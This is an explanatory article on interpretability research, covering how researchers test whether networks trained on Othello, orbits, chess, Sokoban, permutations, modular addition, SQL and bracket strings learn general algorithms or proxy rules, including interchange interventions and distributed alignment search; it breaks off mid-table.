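A rule that applies anywhere on the board wouldn't necessarily use less of the network's capacity, either. The network has to check every square in a single pass, and its architecture can't run one neuron's rule separately at each square. It would need many copies of a general rule, just as a hardware adder repeats a circuit for each bit, and those copies could look much like a list of local rules. L1N421 doesn't seem to be such a copy, because it makes mistakes that a correct general rule wouldn't.

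This reply explains why the network might use local rules, but it doesn't make them correct. An ordinary Othello program never predicts an illegal move, while Othello-GPT predicts one about once in 10,000 predictions. Nobody on the 2024 project checked whether these errors occur where the local rules fail at the same time.

### Testing a model by teaching it something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model has learned by fine-tuning it (training it further) and observing its behaviour. If a model has learned to represent games in terms of boards, it should also use the board when it learns a new task from a few examples. The paper calls this test an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. Unlike probes in the usual sense, it doesn't inspect any mechanism inside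 the model.

For Othello, the test goes as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that two lists of moves leading to the same board always get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record its predictions for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check whether lists that lead to the same board tend to get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards tend to get different ones.

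If φ(x) is the board after moves x, and m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction, the two scores are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

A model that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on the first test and fails the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. They also choose openings that contain the same moves in different orders, so a model can't score well just by noticing that two openings contain the same moves.

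| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The Othello-trained model's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but on this test, its training had not made it any more likely to use the board. It seemed to group boards by their legal moves instead. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board. Even when it got squares wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the right legal moves.

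These results are compatible with the high accuracy of the linear probes. A probe that classifies 99% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about half the time if its errors were independent. The best probe results also come from the middle layers, while the last layers only have to carry information about the next move, and fine-tuning may rely mostly on that information.

The model did better when Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which colour had more discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture without Othello training. So learning Othello gave the network information about the board that it could use for another task. But the low scores on random labels show that, with only 100 examples, it doesn't rely on the full board by default.

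### From orbits to a law of gravity

The best-known use of the test concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much more than orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

A 109-million-parameter transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's coordinates divided into 7,000 bins, predicted new orbits extremely well (R² above 0.9999). Assuming that the planet stays where it is gave a squared error about 6,000 times larger than the model's at one step ahead and about 1,000 times larger at 100 steps.

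In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

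F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, the model predicted the others poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. On five samples they got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that looked up the two most similar known states gave Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was feasible.

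Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and the same range of solar systems. The formulas may differ only because the model's predictions were too irregular for any short formula to fit. The differing formulas are good evidence that the model didn't apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied several other laws.

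The model also didn't need Newton's law to predict its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets and computed each orbit from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. If the intended rule is Newton's law, continuing the ellipse is a proxy that makes no mistakes on the training distribution. The disagreement set, where the proxy and the law give different predictions, contains cases the model never received, such as three heavy bodies pulling on each other.

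### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

The main objection is that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared methods on 50 sets of unfamiliar systems. A linear probe on the unchanged model predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the model had made the force easier to read.

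Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning left the early layers almost unchanged, while the later ones lost most of their similarity to the original. Neurons in those later layers became less correlated with speed and distance, but their correlation with mass didn't fall. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass as the Sun, and the researchers argue that such narrow data led the model to drop variables it had previously represented.

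Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching a model the quantity it is being tested for. In a simulated supernova, where the original models predicted the next state badly, linear probes found almost no information about the gas's internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71.

This is a serious problem for the experiment on our own solar system. Narrow data less clearly explains Vafa and colleagues' other results, because they drew the 100 small datasets and the larger force dataset from systems with a wide range of star masses. The linear probe can't show that the network uses the force, and its predictions were off by about 25% on average.

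Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the coordinate bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with an unrelated random vector, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Vafa and colleagues' model learned this only roughly. A linear prediction of position from the bins' vectors had an R² of 0.86, and the predicted positions for a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters. A network that represents position this imprecisely would have trouble computing the distance r, and even more trouble computing 1/r².

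Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers exact coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model's activations encode the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it were fitting a curve and extending it. With two, they encode the force. The reason is that a short time step Δt gives approximately

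next position = 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt²,

and in these simulations, where every star had the same mass, the acceleration depends only on the current position. The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting many points averages out noise. So choosing the model with the best score would favour Kepler over Newton.

A linear probe recovered the force from Liu and colleagues' curve-fitting models with an R² of about 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, slightly above the correlation of 0.91. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but a linear probe can evidently score that high on a model that doesn't work by computing forces. None of these experiments altered the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly, a kind of test that researchers did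 run with the Othello board.

### Looking ahead in chess

The strongest evidence that networks can learn something more like a procedure comes from research on planning. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move on its own in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves when it does this.

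The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so the researchers can intervene on h4 separately. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square at a time.

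Patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching a square not directly involved averaged only 0.55.

In their most telling intervention, Jenner and colleagues changed only one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. In one attention head, the square of the first move often takes information from the square of the third. Setting the weight for that connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. A probe modelled on this head also predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

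Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found the full algorithm, and they chose positions where looking ahead was especially likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The network also represents alternative lines of play. When Cruz corrupted the squares of one line, the network often switched to the other.

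But the mechanism varies with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Other heads matter more when all three moves go to the same square, and in some types of position no single head has much effect. The model seems to use a set of look-ahead mechanisms for different situations rather than one search procedure, although similar mechanisms seem to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves.

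A working look-ahead mechanism doesn't guarantee the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) converted each layer's activations into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles showed the same signs of look-ahead.

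In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Preferring safety is a good proxy for choosing the best move in most positions, but it fails when the best move is a sacrifice. The network thus has both a look-ahead mechanism and a heuristic that can override it.

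### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jenner and colleagues point to two groups that used linear probes to find look-ahead in networks trained on this game. Bush and colleagues (2025) could tell from each square's activations which way the network would push a box there. In their decisive test, they used levels with a short and a long route and wrote the longer plan into the network by adding the probe's directions for that route to the activations. The network then took the long route.

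Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered much of the planning mechanism from the weights of such a network. Each direction has its own set of activations, which represent pushes in that direction. The weights between these sets extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another path can replace it. Unlike L1N421's rule, this procedure is general in that the same operation extends any path from any square.

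The Sokoban network's architecture makes such a procedure much easier to learn. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square, and recurrent, so it can repeat the same computation many times before and between moves. Othello-GPT is neither, so it would have to learn a separate copy of each step for every square and every layer.

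## How can two mechanisms that give the same answers be told apart?

In the decisive Sokoban experiment, researchers wrote a different plan into the network and checked whether its moves changed as they had predicted. Researchers can use a similar test to choose between two candidate mechanisms. They write both as step-by-step algorithms, look for an intermediate quantity on which the two differ, and change that quantity inside the network. If the two algorithms would give different outputs after the change, the network's actual output is evidence for one of them.

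*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two rules that observation alone cannot tell apart. Each image contains three handwritten digits. The first selects one of the other two, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were close to red and smaller ones close to green, so a network could get every label right from either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers recoloured or replaced a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape rule 26% of the time, as often as the colour rule did.

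The researchers knew which unfamiliar inputs to try, as with `)(` in the bracket example. An edit inside the network doesn't require finding an unfamiliar input, because it can create a new combination of intermediate values from two familiar inputs.

### Swapping one value between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. It starts with a guess that some part R of the network, such as one layer's activations at one position, plays the role of a variable V in a proposed algorithm A. The researcher patches R(s), the activations of R on a source input s, into the network N's run on a base input b. The resulting output is

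N with R ← R(s), run on b.

The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, which gives

A with V ← V(s), run on b.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs (b, s) for which these two outputs are equal. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score on such pairs is ordinary accuracy. The evidence about mechanism comes from pairs of different inputs.

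For brackets, the counting algorithm checks one variable, the total, which is the depth at the end of the string. The nesting algorithm also checks a flag that records whether the depth ever fell below zero.

Suppose the base is `()))` and the source is `(())`. Both algorithms reject the base and accept the source, so the network's answers on these two strings don't show which algorithm it uses. Copying the total from the source run into the base run changes the total to zero, but the flag stays on because the depth was already negative at the third symbol. The network will now accept if it uses counting and reject if it uses nesting.

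| Base | Source | Value copied | Counting predicts | Nesting predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `()))` | `(())` | total | accept | reject |
| `((()` | `(())` | total | accept | accept |
| `(())` | `()))` | flag | accept | reject |

The second row is a control for the first. If the network still rejects in the first row, it may be checking nesting, or the researcher may have copied the wrong activations. If the same swap makes it accept in the second row, the activations do hold the total. In the third row, overwriting the activations that might hold a flag should change nothing if the network is counting, because the counting algorithm has no flag.

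Like the training strings, every string in the table is either nested or has unequal counts, so counting alone classifies them all correctly. The swap in the first row creates the internal state that `())(` would produce, with a total of zero and the flag on, without using a string from the disagreement set.

The useful score is the one on pairs where the two algorithms disagree, because an average over random pairs can hide the difference. Suppose the strings have length 4, half of them nested and half with unequal counts. Six of the ten strings with unequal counts fall below zero at some point, so 30% of bases do. The algorithms predict different results from copying the total only when such a base is paired with a nested source, which happens in 15% of pairs. A network that only counts would therefore match the nesting algorithm's predictions on 85% of pairs.

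The choice of which variable to swap also matters. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested a published account of how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to this account, some attention heads suppress the repeated name, and others then copy the remaining one into the answer. Swaps at the copying heads gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, swaps at the suppressing heads 64.5%, and swaps at unrelated heads about 1%. Most accounts of this task would include some component that outputs the chosen name, so the score for the suppressing heads is more informative. It suggests the account is partly right about the intermediate step.

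### Finding where a variable is stored

A low score can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°,

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

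Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores x₁, and copies h₁ from the source (1, 1) into a run on the base (0, 1). The algorithm would then have 1 for both inputs and give "true". But the network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, which is less than 1.8, and gives "false". The network does follow the algorithm, but it doesn't store x₁ in h₁ alone. The combination h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° equals x₁ exactly, and swapping it always gives the predicted output.

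Even at the wrong location, 30 of the 32 possible swaps of x₁ or x₂ give the predicted output. A similar network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also gave the correct output for all four inputs, but matched the algorithm in only 26 of 32 swaps.

In a real network, a variable may be spread over hundreds of neurons that also store other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues propose, looks for the right directions automatically. Let r_b and r_s be the activation vectors for the base and the source at some layer, and let Q be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length one. These directions span a k-dimensional subspace, and QᵀQr is the part of a vector r that lies in it. The swap replaces only that part:

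r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_b + QᵀQ r_s.

DAS starts with arbitrary directions and makes many such swaps. After each batch it adjusts Q by gradient descent to reduce

L(Q) = average of −log p(y\*),

where y\* is the output the algorithm predicts after the swap and p(y\*) is the probability the network gives it. The network's own weights stay fixed. For the two-neuron network, a solution for x₁ is Q = (cos 20°, sin 20°). The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer and k. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use variables located in this way to predict a model's errors.

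Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned to answer yes when the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm first checks whether each pair matches. A second stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step. Both give the right answer on every input. In the first layer, DAS found directions that gave the first candidate an IIA of 1.00, while the second never got above 0.52, about what guessing would give. A search over groups of whole neurons had reached only 0.60 for the first candidate, so without DAS the researchers might have rejected the better explanation.

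A perfect score can still be misleading. The researchers also tested BERT, an older language model, on deciding whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", again with an IIA of 1.00. But they could split this subspace into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98. The network was apparently carrying both words forward and hadn't yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the object-comparing network gave 0.51, so its variable did represent "these two match".

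These scores come from the same pairs that the researchers used to fit the directions, so they may be somewhat too high. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. Small networks stayed at chance, but very wide ones scored above it, because a large enough space contains directions that happen to work. Even in trained networks, swapping a subspace can produce false positives.

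### Shuffling three or five objects

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) compared candidate mechanisms in a harder task. A model receives a sequence of shuffles of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each shuffle. Five objects have 120 possible orders, and mathematicians call the set of their shuffles S5. Many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into this one.

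The obvious method applies the shuffles one at a time, but, as in Othello, a transformer would soon run out of layers. The associative algorithm instead uses the fact that shuffles can be grouped freely:

a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇a₈ = ((a₁a₂)(a₃a₄))((a₅a₆)(a₇a₈)).

The first layer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the second combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l shuffles, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100. According to *T²MLR* (2026), any transformer that solves the S5 task exactly needs depth that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and this method is the shallowest known solution that transformers can learn.

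The other algorithm starts with parity. Any shuffle can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of the final order depends only on how many odd shuffles the sequence contains, and a transformer can compute it in a few layers. Half of the 120 possible orders are even and half are odd, so a model that used only parity would be right one time in 60. The model also needs a second procedure to find the right order among the 60 with the correct parity. In the parity-associative algorithm, this procedure combines shuffles in growing groups, as the associative algorithm does.

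The algorithms therefore differ in whether parity exists as a separate quantity early in the network. Li and colleagues looked for it with probes and with a form of activation patching. For the patching, they took a "clean" sequence and changed only its first shuffle to make a "corrupted" one with a different final order. They ran the model on the corrupted sequence and restored the clean activations at one layer, for every position up to some point t. If LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted one, the amount restored is

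(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

A value of 1 means the clean answer has fully returned. In the associative algorithm, the final answer depends on information about the first shuffle, and this information moves along the sequence in jumps that double in length. Restoring the activations up to t has no effect once the information has moved past t.

| Test | Associative | Parity first |
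| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe for the full order | works for sequences about twice as long at each layer | the same |
| Probe for parity | doesn't work before the full order is available | works for all lengths from an early layer |
| Patching, both final orders have the same parity | the part to restore doubles at each layer | the same |
| Patching, the final orders have opposite parity | the part to restore doubles at each layer | after the early layers, restoring part of the sequence gives an answer with the wrong parity |

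The last row is the most direct evidence that the model uses parity, because the patch restores other information about the order but leaves the corrupted sequence's parity unchanged.

Li and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 shuffles. Some models matched the first column and others the second, and probing and patching always gave the same classification. Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. The parity-first models also had attention heads that focused on odd shuffles. For three objects, the clearest of these heads attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The figure for the clearest head in an associative model was 3%.

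Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first models did. The parity-first models still got the parity of the answer right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. In a small side experiment, five GPT-2 models, two associative and three parity-first, all learned to handle 25 shuffles. Only the associative ones could also handle 50.

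Using parity can't itself cause these errors, since parity is always a correct fact about the answer. A parity-first model with a sound second procedure would implement an exact algorithm. The errors seem to come from the second procedure, which Li and colleagues suspect is brittle and may rely on memorised cases or further heuristics.

Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-first one if they started from random weights. The researchers could also influence the outcome by training a model on something else before the main task. Training it to predict parity led to the parity-first algorithm, even in Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training it on artificial documents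 in which some shuffles tended to occur together always led to the associative algorithm, while documents of completely random shuffles had no effect.

Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a third algorithm could produce the same patterns. A sharper test is possible for three objects. In the parity-first models, the activations for the six possible orders form a triangular prism, with the even orders on one triangular face and the odd orders on the other. If the model uses this structure, swapping only the parity direction should change each answer to the order at the matching corner of the opposite face.

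### An unusual method that works

The Clock and Pizza networks of 2023 are a case where both mechanisms are right. Both place the numbers a and b on a circle, at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), where w = 2πk/59 and k sets the spacing. The Clock method multiplies these coordinates to get the point at angle w(a + b). Each possible answer c then receives the logit

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

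cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives only half of the required angle, and it flips when the first factor is negative. Absolute values, which neurons can easily compute, solve both problems, because |cos u| − |sin u| is close to cos 2u. The logit becomes

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas are highest when c is the correct sum. They differ in the factor in front, which depends on the distance between a and b and is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers.

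Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics based on this difference. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is low if the distance largely determines the logit, as in Pizza. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to a's vector has the same effect on a logit as the same change to b's. The effects are the same in Pizza because the network uses only the sum of the two vectors, whereas in Clock it multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

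| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention fixed to be uniform (Pizza) | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.4% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. More uniform attention and wider layers made Pizza more likely. The networks they compared answered all held-out pairs correctly, so the unfamiliar method did not indicate a fault.

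The Clock label now looks doubtful. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons that use the same spacing, across 703 trained networks. Networks with ordinary attention and those with uniform attention had nearly the same representation, the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in such a group of neurons, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The two metrics do separate the networks, but they test consequences of the formulas and don't show that any network multiplies the coordinates as the Clock method requires.

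### When the true mechanism isn't on the list

A test between two candidates can at best pick the better one, and both may be wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues studied this problem with a procedure that starts with a set of candidate mechanisms. It repeatedly makes the easiest permitted edit for which the remaining candidates predict different results, then discards those that predicted the wrong one. It stops when no permitted edit can separate the rest. If the true mechanism was in the original set, every remaining candidate matches the network on all permitted edits, within a small tolerance. On the coloured digits, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

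The researchers also built networks that no candidate described. These networks computed an internal reading of the first digit, but a separate component determined which of the other digits they selected. In every candidate, the selection depended on the internal reading, so the procedure did not call for testing that dependence. When the permitted edits included changes to that reading up to the largest size tested, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee and no sign of a problem. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees, so it is worth testing some predictions that all the candidates share.

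### Writing a database query without the database

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose turning such tests into a standard evaluation with pass rates. Their example is translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request might ask for the "url" from a "safekeeping copy", while the database's description, or schema, lists a table named `backup` with a column named `website`. The correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. The intended rule is to use the names in the schema, and a proxy is to guess which names usually go with the words in the request.

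Two copies of a 33-million-parameter model were trained, one with the schema in every example and one without it. The copy trained without the schema couldn't learn to look names up, but it still got 93.5% of table and column names right on the test set.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| no | yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
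| yes | no | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| yes | yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

For the evaluation, the researchers made 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. Let Δ be the change this causes in the model's preference for the correct name over the alternative, measured as a difference in logits. A model passes on a pair if it satisfies three rules:

1. The schema word matters: |Δ| is at least 0.4.
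2. The effect can be located: restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, recovers at least 90% of Δ.
3. The mechanism is reused: the layer that most often achieves this across all pairs also does so for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs and the other on 59. Habibi and colleagues contrast this 17-point gap with the gap of about 5 points in accuracy on names. But the gap on whole queries was 22 points, and the table also includes a simpler test. Removing the schema reduces the first model's accuracy on names from 99.1% to 40.4%, while the second model never needed a schema.

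The 59% is more troubling. A model that never had a schema in training can't have learned to look names up in one, so these passes are probably false positives. Rule 1 makes false positives easy to get because it accepts a change in either direction and doesn't require the model's preferred answer to change, and almost any word in a prompt can shift the logits a little. Rule 2 is also a weaker check than it seems. The two prompts differ in only one word, so restoring that word's activation before the first layer would recreate the original run completely, whatever the mechanism. Restoring it just after the first few layers may have nearly the same effect, and layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the first model's passes.

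The study is also small, with 100 pairs per model, so a rough 95% interval for the 17-point gap runs from 4 to 30 points. Each of the five types of word change had only 20 pairs, and for two of the types the models differed by a single pair. The average difference in Δ between the models is 1.23 in the paper's text but 0.93 in its table. The model trained with schemas also came out ahead by 10 to 20 points when other thresholds were used for the rules. However, the study compared only one trained model of each kind, and the shuffling experiments showed that even the order of the training data can change what a model learns.

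The position paper by Habibi and colleagues makes a reasonable case for testing mechanisms as well as answers. Its rules would be stricter if they required a particular output, as an interchange intervention does. If the base schema has a column called `website` and the source schema has one called `link`, a model that looks up names should write `link` after the swap, while one that guesses from the request should keep writing whichever name it usually pairs with "url".

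## Can internals seen on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

An interchange intervention can show which of two algorithms a network follows, but people who rely on a model mostly want to know what it will do with inputs nobody has tried yet. Two groups have tried to predict this from networks' internals on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues, who trained the 270 bracket models, asked which rule each model would follow on strings where counting and nesting give different answers. They found internal patterns that predict behaviour without causing it. Huang and colleagues asked whether a single language model would answer a particular unfamiliar prompt correctly, and found that causal variables predict this best.

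### Three rules behind one score

The bracket models have only 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so weights that don't help reduce the error tend to end up near zero. They trained 15 models for each combination, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training strings. Every model got at least 99% of the held-out familiar strings right.

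The researchers then gave each model 1,000 strings from the disagreement set, which the nesting rule rejects and the counting rule accepts. The share a model rejects therefore indicates which rule it is closer to. One cluster of models rejected almost none of the strings, and another rejected most of them.

A third cluster of 18 models rejected about 55% of the disagreement set, accepting strings that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. (At length 20, 92,378 of the set's 167,960 strings, or 55%, begin with a closing bracket.) On familiar strings, this rule alone would score only about 75%, because it would accept every nested string but also about half of the others. These models must therefore do something else as well.

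Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is a vestigial circuit, meaning one that was useful early in training but no longer is. On this account, the model has learned to suppress the circuit on familiar strings, but the suppression fails on unfamiliar ones. All 18 models had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the models with those settings. Every one-layer model with weight decay learned to count, as expected if weight decay removes circuits that are no longer useful. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting also went through a stage of rejecting about 55% of the test strings. This evidence comes from outputs and training settings, so the leftover circuit is still a hypothesis.

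The models may not need to suppress anything, though. A rule that requires both equal counts and an opener at the start is right on every familiar string. The counts are always equal on the test strings, so only the first symbol matters there, and a model with this combined rule would appear to use the first symbol alone. The first-symbol check would still be redundant, and weight decay could still remove it.

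Depth had a large effect. No one-layer model learned to check nesting, which fits the two-layer construction described earlier. Two-layer models mostly tended to check nesting, and only 2% rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings. Three-layer models varied the most. Of the 90, 20 rejected under 10% of the strings and 13 rejected at least 90%. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to check nesting, but one-layer and three-layer models more likely to count. So which rule is "simplest" seems to depend on the network.

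Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, sometimes changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. The number of heads made no significant difference. The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, and every one rejected more than 60% of the test strings.

The models cluster less neatly than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe rule-following as categorical. While 66 models accepted every test string, as counting predicts, only three rejected every one. Only 53% of the models ended up rejecting either under 20% or over 80% of the strings, and the first-symbol models account for another 7%. Many of the rest had learned something in between.

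### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues tried to predict a model's rule without using the test strings by looking at attention from the end-of-string token to each bracket in familiar strings. They call position j a violation if the depth there is negative, that is, o(j) < c(j). A head tracks violations on a string if, for some threshold t, its attention is at least t on every violation and below t at every other position, or the reverse. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

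Nearly all hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the final depth is negative, and to the other positions if it isn't.

| String | Depth after each symbol | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `()))))` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | symbols 3 to 6 | symbols 3 to 6 |
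| `())(((` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | symbol 3 | all except symbol 3 |
| `())(()` (unfamiliar) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | symbol 3 | all except symbol 3 |

Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both. No such head appeared in any model's first layer. A first-layer head can't track violations in general, because its attention depends only on individual symbols and their positions, and no earlier layer has computed the depth.

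The prediction is that a model with a hierarchical head will check nesting. For the 180 models with two or three layers, the researchers counted a model as checking nesting if it rejected more than half of the test strings. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96% met this threshold. But only 68% of the models that checked nesting had the head, so its absence is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave. Other researchers had already shown that a transformer can check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

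Most two-layer models lean towards nesting anyway, so the 96% is less impressive than it looks. A fairer measure is the AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen nesting model higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out models, first choosing these models at random and then holding out every model with a particular depth and weight decay.

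| Predictor | Random models held back | Whole setting held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
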